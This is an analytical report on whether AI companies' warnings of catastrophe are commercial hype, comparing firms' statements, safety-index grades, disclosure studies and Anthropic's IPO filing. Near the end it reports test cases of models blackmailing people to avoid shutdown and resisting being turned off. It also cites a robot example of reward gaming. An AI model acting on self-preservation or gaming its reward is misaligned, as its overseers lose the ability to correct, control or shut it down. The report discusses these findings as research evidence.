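# Why some AI companies warn of catastrophe and others dismiss it, and what this says about the hype explanation

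## The claim that AI warnings are hype, and what it predicts

The leaders of several companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence say publicly that it could kill very large numbers of people or escape human control. Leaders of other companies that sell similar products call such warnings exaggerated or avoid the subject. The split became obvious in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the industry to slow its most advanced work. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia pushed back, according to *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S*, in Tom's Guide.

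Many critics say AI companies warn of catastrophe because the warnings serve their commercial interests. This report calls that claim the hype hypothesis. Catastrophic risk means the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. It does not include job losses, which executives at these companies also talk about. The hypothesis concerns only the companies' motives, and whether a company warns for money or from conviction does not determine whether the danger is real.

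OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, develops Gemini, and Musk's company xAI develops Grok. Microsoft sells AI through its office software and cloud service and has long been OpenAI's partner. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram and develops its own models. Mistral is a French AI developer, and DeepSeek and Z.ai are Chinese ones. Alibaba is a Chinese online retailer that also has a large cloud business and develops the Qwen models. Nvidia makes most of the chips the others use to train their models.

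OpenAI and Anthropic are AI-only companies. Almost all their revenue comes from AI models, and they depend on outside investors to pay for the next one. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Alibaba are established companies with large profits from search, advertising, office software or shopping, so they could survive if AI failed commercially.

Companies also differ on whether to publish a finished model's weights, the billions of numerical parameters set during training. A developer with closed weights keeps them on machines it controls and sells access to the model, so it can monitor how customers use it, refuse some requests and withdraw the product. A developer with open weights publishes them, so anyone can download, run and alter the model, including by removing its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba publish weights, and for years Meta was the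 best-known company to do so.

These companies don't divide into those that warn and those that don't as neatly as the September quarrel suggests, because colleagues within a company disagree. Alexandr Wang, who works for Zuckerberg as Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in 2026 that humanity may lose control of AI that improves itself, as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

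### Three versions of the hype hypothesis

People who call the warnings hype mean different things by it. Some think the warnings impress customers and investors (the sales version), others think they help companies win rules that burden their rivals (the capture version), and others think they draw attention away from harms AI is already causing (the distraction version). Several critics hold more than one of these views.

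Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that warnings of catastrophe help AI companies attract investors. He points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering trillion-dollar share listings while the technology burns cash and the business model remains speculative. Investors asked to pay that much have to believe they are buying the most powerful technology ever made, and the claim that it might end civilisation supports that belief. He adds that a technology this powerful would surely also be able to handle routine office tasks such as email.

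Richard Seymour similarly argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that an insider who says the product might wipe out humanity is also saying that the work matters more than any other and deserves unprecedented investment. He calls this "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that inflates the thing it criticises. Seymour also argues, according to a summary in Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), that the warnings justify the race itself, because a company that thinks of itself as careful can always say that if it slowed down, a careless one would overtake it. The technology critic Paris Marx argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that the warnings are also aimed at the press, because stories of rogue AI agents get coverage that impresses investors.

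In *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, published in The Straits Times, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson recalls that in 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2 as too dangerous to release, then released it anyway, and little happened except that people grew more curious about OpenAI. She also cites persuasion research going back to the 1940s, which found that speakers convince educated or sceptical audiences better when they admit the weaknesses of their own case. GPT-2 is a fair example of a warning that proved wrong and brought publicity, but it doesn't show that OpenAI wanted the publicity. Most of Olson's recent examples are about lost jobs and software break-ins, which fall outside catastrophic risk. When she wrote in April 2026, she thought talk of extinction had gone out of fashion, but it had returned by September.

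During the September dispute, the newsletter Big Technology argued against the sales version of the hype claim. Marketing is supposed to bring growth, but the warnings brought calls for hearings and pauses when OpenAI and Anthropic had to grow fast to justify their valuations, and they could easily have hurt both companies' share listings. In the newsletter's view, the warnings would count as a massive failure if they were marketing. Altman did say that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment". Michael Burry, the investor who foresaw the American housing crash, thinks the delay still fits the sales version, according to Tom's Guide, because it buys time and makes the technology sound even more formidable. He may be right, but if both listing and delaying count as support for the hypothesis, the timing of a listing can't be evidence for it.

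Burry also holds the regulatory capture version of this claim, in which a company shapes rules to protect itself from competitors. He argues that Chinese and open-source developers are narrowing OpenAI and Anthropic's lead, and that an agreed slowdown would stop them from closing the gap. HK01's *AI末日論｜「大空頭」炮轟AI巨頭！嘴喊人類存亡 心裏是估值算盤* gives his other reasons. He thinks that today's language models can never become a general intelligence, so there is nothing to slow down, and that the companies want to cover up faltering growth. The first of these reasons is about the technology, and someone could accept it and still think Amodei is sincere but mistaken.

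Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, is the best-known proponent of the capture version. He accuses AI companies of spreading fear to win over regulators. Alvaro Bedoya, a former official of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, makes a narrower argument that the law should not let large AI companies coordinate in ways that shut out cheaper competitors. Coordination could have that effect whatever the companies' motives.

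The distraction version comes mostly from people who study what AI does now. The linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington told the BBC that the companies are in effect saying "look over here" while they damage the environment and exploit workers, as the Tech Policy Lab reported in *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). She called the warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". Seymour gives a longer list of neglected harms: employers who use the mere prospect of automation to hold down wages, data centres that consume water and energy, and poorly protected systems that criminals can use for fraud and blackmail.

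Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, tells this version as a history. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and agreed to ask for more research whenever evidence turned against them. Other industries copied the method. AI executives, he argues, invented a different one: pointing at a huge future danger to make present dangers look small. In early 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act with discrimination and deepfakes in mind. In March, Musk and others published an open letter calling for a moratorium, which no company observed, and in May the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement on extinction. By September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the statement's words and praising voluntary rules,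 and some months later, Kayser-Bril writes, she pushed to weaken the Act.

Kayser-Bril describes a sequence of events but has no document or witness that connects the steps. He thinks a secret plan is unlikely and supposes that the companies noticed what worked. His comparison with tobacco also raises a problem for his explanation. He says cigarette makers and nuclear operators found it profitable to play down danger. If so, it is unclear why OpenAI and Anthropic would find it more profitable to emphasize danger, and why Meta would not.

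In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assessed the distraction argument claim by claim. One claim is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that the talk caused it, and the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry. Another claim is that the talk steers politicians towards remote dangers, but California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one about catastrophic risk. They concluded that the argument is largely unsupported, while granting that some distraction could occur. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 letter, and the analysis predates the events of 2026. It also tests only whether the warnings distract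 people, so it can't rule out that a company hoped they would.

The capture and distraction versions are in tension, because companies want regulation that hurts somebody else in the first but want to be left alone in the second. *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* (2026), the BBC article in which Bender appeared, describes critics who think the warnings imply that regulators should stand aside because only these companies can build the technology responsibly (passage reposted by Information for Practice). A company could want one kind of rule and fear another, such as a licence for very large models but no liability for biased ones. But a critic who holds both versions needs to say which rules the company wanted.

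The hype explanation doesn't always assume that companies are insincere. Serazio says that the warnings are part of the sell "intentional or not", and the science writer Philip Ball, in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, suggests that the technology giants have come to believe their own myth. On their view, even a sincere warning works as an advertisement. This is a claim about whether warnings help sales, and it leaves open why companies issue them.

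Critics of the industry also disagree among themselves. Jacobin published Seymour's article and, a day later, Leigh Phillips's reply, *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), in which Phillips urges the left to stop dismissing the danger as criti-hype.

### The argument from the companies that do not warn

All three versions explain why a company would warn. They have less to say about companies that don't, and the journalist Garrison Lovely built a counter-argument on that gap in December 2024, in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, published at Obsolete. Others have made the same case since. Set out in steps, it runs:

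1. Warnings of catastrophe pay, and AI companies issue them because they pay. (This is the hype hypothesis.)
2. Companies in the AI market have similar commercial incentives.
3. A message that pays one company pays the others.
4. So all of these companies, or nearly all, should warn.
5. Many do not.

At least one of the first three lines must be wrong. Lovely argues that the first is wrong, and concludes that commercial interest alone does not explain the warnings.

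He supports the fifth line with a survey of technology executives' public statements. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, and Musk was the only current leader of such a firm he found saying outright that AI could end humanity. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, had called the fear of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Andy Jassy, who succeeded Bezos as chief executive, wrote to shareholders in 2024 about the astonishing benefits he expected from AI and didn't mention extinction. When a television interviewer asked Apple's Tim Cook about extinction, he called for regulation and didn't answer the question.

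Nvidia is the most informative of these cases. Its value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in about two years because other companies were buying its chips, so few companies stood to gain more from a general belief in AI's power. Yet Huang told a *New Yorker* writer in 2023 that AI was no different from a microwave oven and that he had never once worried about it. If frightening people sold AI, he would have had a strong reason to frighten them. His case is much weaker evidence against the capture version, because Nvidia sells to the challengers as well as the leaders and would lose customers if rules held any of them back.

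Lovely also compared companies with their own past. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By November 2023, when OpenAI was far richer, he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and his best-known essay of 2024 didn't mention extinction. Amodei's main publication that year was long and mostly hopeful. So the warnings softened as the commercial stakes rose, the opposite of what the sales version predicts. Later events weakened this part of the argument, because both men were warning about AI again in September 2026, when the commercial stakes were higher than ever.

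Some people who warn of catastrophe have nothing to sell. Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern machine learning who stayed out of the big companies, warns of extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, another founder, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book on the subject in 2014. Marketing departments therefore didn't have to invent the idea, though companies can still make commercial use of an idea that others sincerely believe. Lovely quotes an unnamed employee of one leading company who had discussed the matter privately with most of the people involved and thought their concern was usually genuine. This is some evidence of sincerity, but it comes from an insider and won't persuade anyone who already doubts insiders.

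The argument depends mostly on its second and third steps, and both are weak. One is the claim that the companies have similar incentives. They all want to sell AI, but an impressive warning helps most when a company depends on investors' money, and Microsoft does not. An established company also has more to lose, because people who learn to fear its AI may come to distrust its search engine too. A company that publishes its models' weights gives them to anyone with enough computers, so if it warned that the technology could kill millions, it would be accusing itself of recklessness. A reader of Lovely's article made much the same objection, quoting a paper on open AI. Two companies tied to Microsoft had taken different positions, each of which suited its own interests. GitHub, which Microsoft owns and which hosts other people's code, argued against regulating open-source AI, while OpenAI,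 Microsoft's partner, argued that models above a certain threshold should not be open.

The step from one company to all of them fails even more easily. A warning may only work for a company that people believe is near the front. Few people would be impressed, for example, if Apple warned that its voice assistant could cause a catastrophe. A company may also choose to sound reassuring because a rival already sounds alarmed. So the argument defeats a crude hype hypothesis, that warnings of catastrophe help any company sell AI. It doesn't refute the hypothesis that warnings help only under certain conditions, but anyone who holds that view should state the conditions so that they can be checked against the companies.

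The dismissals deserve the same suspicion as the warnings. In 2014, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting to get him to tone down his talk of AI danger, according to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Lovely cites. Metz writes that Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm. AI companies have an obvious commercial motive for saying that AI is safe, just as most industries have had for saying the same of their own products.

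### What three explanations predict

Three explanations of who warns are specific enough to test.

The business-model explanation adds a condition to the hype hypothesis. Warnings help companies that must keep raising money on the promise of a world-changing product, but hurt companies that have other products and a brand to protect. The open-weights explanation is also commercial, but it accounts for the dismissals better than for the warnings. If governments believed advanced models were as dangerous as weapons, they would restrict published weights first, because nobody can recall them. Companies that publish weights therefore have a strong reason to call the danger remote, while companies that sell access to closed weights can present their control as a safety feature.

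According to the prior-beliefs explanation, AI leaders mostly keep expressing the views on AI's dangers that they put on record before they had a large commercial stake in it, whether or not those views are profitable. Altman's February 2015 warning came almost a year before OpenAI existed, and Musk's warnings began before he founded xAI. Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, chose "more hysterical". His answer is weaker evidence because Facebook was already investing in AI.

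| Explanation | Who should warn | Who should stay silent or dismiss the risk | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business model | AI-only companies | Established companies | An established company that warns, or AI-only companies that don't |
| Open weights | Companies that keep weights closed | Companies that publish weights | A company that warns while it publishes, or changes its policy on weights and not its message |
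| Prior beliefs | Companies whose leaders feared AI early | Companies whose leaders doubted the danger early or ignored it | A leader whose message follows the business, or a company whose message survives a change of leader |

More than one of these explanations could be true, and their causes overlap. Someone who fears AI may found an AI company to build it more carefully, may need investors to do so, and may keep the weights closed out of the same fear. All three explanations predict that such a company would warn of catastrophe. Anthropic comes close to this description, so it is a poor test on its own. Comparing it with OpenAI is a better test, because both are AI-only companies that sell access to closed models, and any lasting difference in how they talk about catastrophe needs another cause. Google DeepMind, whose chief executive warns from inside an established company, doesn't fit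 the business-model explanation well. Mistral depends on investors' money and publishes weights, so the business-model explanation predicts that it will warn and the open-weights explanation predicts that it won't.

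## How the differences between companies are measured

Testing the three explanations requires a fair record of which companies warn of catastrophe. A handful of quotations isn't enough, because it is easy to pick ones that make a company look frightened or relaxed. To get a fairer record, some researchers gather what a few AI developers have said about catastrophe, and others search the official documents of hundreds or thousands of companies for any mention of AI risk.

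### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the March 2023 letter calling for a moratorium, regularly grades AI developers on safety. One of its criteria, "Extreme-Risk Transparency & Engagement", covers whether a company and its leaders publicly recognise that AI could do catastrophic harm, and whether they raise the subject themselves and back it with evidence. The institute also considers how often, how specifically and how prominently they do so. It draws on official blogs, testimony, leaders' remarks and signed statements. It excludes technical safety papers, formal safety frameworks and model cards (developers' descriptions of a model's tests and limits) because it assesses them under other headings.

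Leaving out documents such as safety frameworks helps this comparison, because a company may publish one in response to a government's wishes. A chief executive who brings up extinction in an interview does so voluntarily.

In its summer 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) treated talk about catastrophe as one of six items in a group called Information Sharing. Two of the others were whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its chatbot and whether it had answered the institute's own questionnaire. Six outside experts graded seven companies using evidence from the institute. Each expert gives a company one letter, from A to F, for the whole group, so a company could earn a decent grade without ever mentioning extinction. The institute averages the letters and keeps the individual ones confidential.

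In the summer 2026 edition, the institute covered nine companies, having added Alibaba and Mistral since the previous summer. It also renamed the group "Information Sharing and Public Messaging" and added lobbying to it, which was part of a governance group in 2025. A 2026 grade therefore combines what a company says about catastrophe with what it tells lawmakers about regulation. An A goes to companies that campaign for stronger safety standards, and the description of a D includes "messaging downplays risks." Because the grades from the two years measure different things, the institute's written descriptions are the better guide.

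| Company | Information Sharing grade, summer 2025 | The institute's description of talk about extreme risks, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A- | Company and leaders among the most consistent and proactive |
| OpenAI | B | Company and leaders sometimes raise it; Altman has become slightly more optimistic |
| Google DeepMind | B | DeepMind's leaders raise it regularly; Google's leaders do not |
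| xAI | C+ | Company does not raise it; Musk does |
| Meta | D | Muted in the past; more emphasis since the 2025 change of leadership |
| Z.ai | D | Company does not raise it; leaders increasingly do |
| DeepSeek | F | Company and its leadership do not raise it; researchers and policy staff have begun to, a little |
| Alibaba | Not rated | Company and leaders rarely raise it |
| Mistral | Not rated | Company rarely raises it; leaders dismiss it |

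The institute reprints notes from earlier editions beside its 2026 updates, which shows which companies have changed position. Meta changed the most, as the institute had earlier credited Zuckerberg and LeCun with the strongest case against existential risk at any major company. Anthropic's warnings became sharper, while the institute judged that the company's safety commitments became weaker. The description of OpenAI hardly changed. The 2026 updates were written before the September 2026 dispute.

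The institute is not neutral, because its purpose is to reduce large-scale risks and it treats a willingness to discuss them as a sign of caution. An executive who had studied the question and concluded that the danger was small would lose marks for saying so. This bias affects the grades more than the evidence, because the institute quotes what people said and links to the originals, though it still chooses what to quote.

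A bigger difficulty is that the institute counts "societal-scale disruption" as catastrophic, so its record includes warnings about jobs. Its entry for Anthropic lists Amodei's forecast about entry-level office work alongside his warnings about biological weapons. The problem is worse for DeepSeek, whose entry would contain very little without the remarks about jobs. The institute thinks the company's researchers are engaging a little more with existential risk, but its main example is Chen Deli, a researcher who told a conference that AI would free people from work completely and that this would shake society.

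The institute also leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. It chooses companies by how well their best models perform. That is reasonable for a safety report card, but it excludes Huang, one of the most prominent people to play down the danger.

### Who signed the two statements

Signatures on public statements are easier to compare than speeches. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much more demanding statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it.

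Leaders of four of the nine companies in the index signed the 2023 sentence, according to the Future of Life Institute:

- **Anthropic:** Dario Amodei, the company's president Daniela Amodei, and the co-founders Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah
- **OpenAI:** Altman, the co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and the board member Adam D'Angelo
- **Google DeepMind:** Hassabis, the co-founder Shane Legg and the chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim
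- **xAI:** the co-founders Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu

The institute lists nobody at Meta, Mistral or the three Chinese companies. A missing signature seems to be poor evidence of what somebody thinks, though, because Musk is also missing from the list and he had been calling AI an existential threat since 2014.

For the 2025 statement it names one person, Peng Zhang, the chief executive of Z.ai. (It does give companies credit for signing a statement it wrote itself.)

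Company leaders could sign the first statement and carry on building AI, but signing the second meant agreeing that they should stop. The institute's lists show that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis signed only the first, as a supporter of the hype hypothesis would expect. But someone who sincerely feared AI could also refuse to sign the second, for example because he thought a ban would fail or that careful companies should develop the technology first, so the signatures are consistent with both hype and sincere fear.

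Peng Zhang's signature is harder to explain by commercial motives. His company, Z.ai, publishes its models' weights, and he endorsed a ban on the most advanced product its industry hopes to make. But this is only one act, and Z.ai's official communications still don't discuss extreme risks.

### Most companies say nothing

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) looked well beyond the AI industry, estimating which AI risks the world's 1,000 largest listed companies acknowledge in their own documents. They took the 100 largest by market value in December 2025 and drew another 100 at random from the remaining 900. Each randomly drawn company counted nine times in the estimates because it represented nine companies.

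The researchers searched company websites, retrieved every company's latest annual report, used AI agents to look for anything they had missed, and wrote to the companies to ask for corrections. Only 16 companies replied. The final set contained 539 documents. A language model compared the relevant passages with a list of 24 AI risks, and a human reviewer checked the result for every company and every risk. To count as acknowledging a risk, a company only had to recognise that the risk existed or was relevant. It did not have to describe any response.

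Even so, an estimated 62% of the 1,000 companies (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%) acknowledged no AI risk, compared with 32% of the 100 largest. Companies that mentioned risks mostly chose familiar ones, above all discrimination, which 41 of the 100 largest acknowledged. Four acknowledged that AI might acquire dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or copying itself, and two acknowledged misalignment, which means AI acting against human goals.

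Most of these companies are banks, manufacturers, drug makers and other businesses that would not be expected to discuss human extinction. The more relevant group is the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI, including Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. Eleven of the 13 acknowledged discrimination as a risk, and two acknowledged misalignment. Saeri and colleagues also found no relationship between how many companies mentioned a risk and how severe 272 experts on AI risk judged it to be.

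These figures may understate how much companies say about catastrophe. One category covers both malicious software and biological weapons, so some of the 35 companies in the top 100 that acknowledged it may have had mass death in mind. The researchers also left out model cards, as well as interviews and speeches that a company had not published as its official position, so Hassabis's warnings in such interviews don't count for Alphabet. They sampled only publicly traded companies, so OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek are missing.

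Studies of annual reports give a similar picture. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 30,000 reports that listed American companies filed for 2020 to 2024. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% to 43%, but most of the mentions concerned new regulations, lawsuits or falling behind competitors. A close reading of the AI passages from 50 companies, including Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia, found nothing about dangerous capabilities. The big technology companies tended to attribute the danger to other people misusing AI and rarely to their own part in building it.

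*The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to read 9,821 British annual reports. In 2025, 41% of the reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4% had a mostly substantive discussion, meaning one that described a specific mechanism along with concrete controls or targets. Jaworski and Sutton sorted the risks into ten categories, from cybersecurity to national security, none of which was catastrophe. To check for missing risks, they had the model label 100 mentions of AI risk without preset categories, and no new theme emerged.

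Companies seldom volunteer that their industry might do terrible harm, so silence about catastrophic risk needs no special explanation. Microsoft or Alibaba can stay quiet about extinction for the same ordinary reasons as any other company. This somewhat weakens the argument based on companies that do not warn, because a silent company may never have considered whether a warning would benefit it. The few companies that warn do need explaining, as do, to a lesser extent, those like Mistral whose leaders choose to call the danger exaggerated when they could have said nothing.

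Counting mentions also can't show what a company is using a warning for. To study this, De, Lima and Zou (2026) read 75 safety documents from three chatbot companies for *What is Safety?*. The companies presented the risks as broad and urgent and themselves as responsible guardians, but they spread responsibility so widely across companies, users and governments that nobody was clearly accountable. This fits the capture version of the hype hypothesis. But the wording can't establish the motive, because a company that sincerely feared its own technology might write in much the same way.

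### What companies tell investors

Documents written for investors are a useful check on what executives say in places such as podcasts, where they have much more freedom. An American listed company must describe the most significant risks to its business or its shares in its annual report. If the description is false or incomplete, the company may face regulatory action, lawsuits and even criminal charges, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain. Before a company first sells shares to the public, it must make similar disclosures in its prospectus, part of a filing called an S-1.

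An executive's public statements can differ widely from what the company tells investors. Musk said in January 2026 that building AI data centres in space was "a no-brainer". His rocket company, SpaceX, told investors in its draft prospectus that the same plans relied on unproven technology and might never be commercially viable, according to Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable*.

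The risk factors that companies disclose to investors are a weaker check for catastrophic risk, because the law pushes companies towards listing dangers. As Reuters notes, risk factors also protect a company from later lawsuits, so a careful lawyer will include dangers that the executives think very unlikely. A company that doesn't mention catastrophe may still see a danger, because its duty is to tell investors what might hurt the company, and a threat to everybody can fall outside that duty.

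Two of the AI companies in this comparison now have public filings. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) dates from 20 May, after it announced its merger with xAI. Anthropic announced in June that it had submitted a confidential draft, and its full filing became public on 26 October. Amodei's September call for a slowdown therefore came while his company was preparing to sell shares, which is relevant to assessing the hype hypothesis.

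Anthropic warns investors in its IPO filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might resist being shut down or resort to blackmail to stay in operation, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It adds that AI that helps build its successors could advance faster than the company can test and safeguard it, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The company also concedes that it may misjudge whether a model is safe to release and that its rivals may not adopt similar safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

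Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. But page counts prove little. Jay Ritter, who studies share listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list many risks. Much of Anthropic's section covers ordinary risks, such as losing key staff.

The newsletter writer thezvi read the filing closely for *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and was struck by how little it contains about extinction. He thinks Anthropic discusses the subject impersonally, plays down the danger "quite a lot" and tries to sound as much like a normal company as it can. If he is right, this counts against the sales version of the hype hypothesis, in which warnings of extinction are meant to impress investors. A company that believed the warnings had that effect would be unlikely to play down the danger in the document written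 for investors.

A supporter of the sales version could fairly reply that lawyers tone down everything in a prospectus, and that by October investors had already heard the stronger warnings elsewhere. The founders' letter in the filing also comes closer to what the critics describe, because the danger helps to make the product sound important. The founders write that "to build AI is to harness cognition itself" and that anything so powerful can do harm as well as good, and they present the share sale as a step towards reducing the danger.

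OpenAI's prospectus would make the best comparison. In June, Axios predicted in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) that OpenAI's filing would be public before Anthropic priced its shares. In September, Semafor asked in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how the lawyers then working for both companies would describe the possible end of civilisation as a risk factor. Altman's decision to postpone OpenAI's listing may delay the comparison.

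### The labels used from here on

The index entries for Google and xAI show why one label per company is too few. DeepMind's leaders warn while Google's talk about the benefits, and Musk warns while xAI publishes nothing on the subject. So the company, its chief executive and its senior scientists each get a label of their own:

- **Warn:** has said plainly that AI poses a catastrophic risk, and has not since played this down.
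- **Mixed:** has warned but has also played the danger down, or touches on it only in passing.
- **Silent:** talks about AI without raising the subject, or hardly speaks in public.
- **Dismiss:** has called the danger exaggerated, unscientific or a distraction.

Official posts, testimony and filings count as company statements, but a risk factor in a prospectus is not enough by itself for the label "warn", because lawyers have other reasons to include it. Scientists' statements count towards a company's record only if they were made while the scientists worked there, which matters for Meta because LeCun left in November 2025. When someone's message changes, the label includes a date. When a speaker discusses jobs and catastrophe together, only the part about catastrophe affects the label.

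## Anthropic and OpenAI, two similar businesses that warn differently

Anthropic and OpenAI sell much the same things: a chatbot, a coding tool, and access to their models for other companies to build on. Both are AI-only companies and keep the weights of their best models closed, although OpenAI published the weights of two smaller ones in August 2025.

The two companies are also now about the same size. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had passed $65 billion. In late September Axios put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion, also citing unnamed sources, so both figures are uncertain. Anthropic started far behind. Amodei said in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post that its revenue went from nothing to $100 million in 2023, reached $1 billion in 2024 and passed $4 billion around the middle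 of 2025. By September 2026 a share listing could have valued Anthropic at $2 trillion, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). OpenAI was also considering a listing until Altman postponed it.

OpenAI and Anthropic are more alike legally than their histories suggest. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and a non-profit foundation still controls the company that sells ChatGPT. Anthropic has been a business from the start, but a trust whose members own no shares in the company can choose most of its directors. Both companies are public benefit corporations, so their directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit.

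The difference in customers is probably more important. OpenAI became a household name through ChatGPT and has earned most of its revenue from individual subscribers, while Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* covers what it means to be a consumer technology company and whether OpenAI should sell advertising.

### Amodei before and after Anthropic

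Amodei worked on AI safety years before he had a large commercial stake in it. In 2016, when he was at Google, he and Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic with him, led a paper on AI accidents called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In its examples, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter, or switch off its own camera because its reward depends on seeing no mess. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* says that researchers can study such failures without invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligence, and Amodei wasn't yet warning the public of catastrophe when it came out.

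He joined OpenAI that year, became its vice-president of research and helped to create GPT-2 and GPT-3. He told Fortune (2023) that his group left because it held two beliefs more strongly than most of its colleagues did. One was that models would keep improving, almost without limit, as developers gave them more computing power. The other was that making models bigger was not enough. He later said at the Council on Foreign Relations that OpenAI's leaders generally accepted the argument about computing power, but that a technology that important also had to be built well, and that the models were unpredictable and hard to control. OpenAI is now his company's main rival, and founders like to describe such splits as matters of principle. Still, the group left before either company had a successful chatbot, when much less money was at stake.

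Amodei's own statements about AI risk are less precise than the 25% "p(doom)", or chance that AI destroys humanity, often attributed to him. In July 2023 he told Fortune (2023) that things would probably go really well but that there was a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%", that they would go wrong. He added that nobody should "freak out" about existential danger, which was not going to arrive tomorrow.

The 25% seems to come from Logan Bartlett's podcast in October 2023, where Amodei said the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation might be between 10% and 25%, including misuse and conflict between nations as well as failures of the AI itself. Almost two years later, an interviewer asked him on stage for his p(doom). He said he hated the term, then gave a single figure of 25% for the chance that things would go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on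 AI* (2025). Other people have restated this as a 25% chance of extinction.

The estimate changed little while Anthropic's revenue grew from almost nothing to billions. An executive who chose the number to impress investors would have had many chances to choose a more useful one. But an executive risks nothing by repeating a forecast like this, and almost no outcome could prove it wrong.

His tone changed more than his estimate. In October 2024 he published "Machines of Loving Grace", a 14,000-word essay on how well things could go. Obsolete reported that he wrote it partly to counter his reputation as a "doomer". In the essay, he explained that he had said so little about the benefits of AI until then partly because AI companies that dwell on them can sound like propagandists. Critics of the industry could cite this as support, because it implies that a company gains credibility by talking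 about danger, which is close to Parmy Olson's point about persuasion.

By the summer of 2025, Dario Amodei was denying that he talked about danger in order to dominate the industry. He told Fortune (2025) that he got "very angry" when people called him a doomer. He called it an "outrageous lie" that he thought only he could build AI safely and so wanted to control everyone else. He connected his hurry to build useful AI with his father's death, which he said also made him worry about the risks.

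### "The Adolescence of Technology"

Amodei published his longest warning, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in January 2026. He asks the reader to imagine a country appearing around 2027 with 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to work far faster than ordinary humans. He then lists what a national security adviser should fear. The country might have hostile aims of its own. It might obey anyone, including terrorists, or a dictator might use it to seize power over everybody else. It might also disrupt the economy, and very rapid change might have unforeseen effects.

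He rejects two positions on loss of control. The first is that AI will simply do what its makers train it to do. He cites counterexamples from testing. When researchers told Claude in an experiment that it was about to be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the switch, and models from other companies often did the same. The second is that powerful AI will inevitably seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. He thinks people who argue this mistake a neat theory about incentives for a proof, and that AI systems have repeatedly turned out messier than such theories predict.

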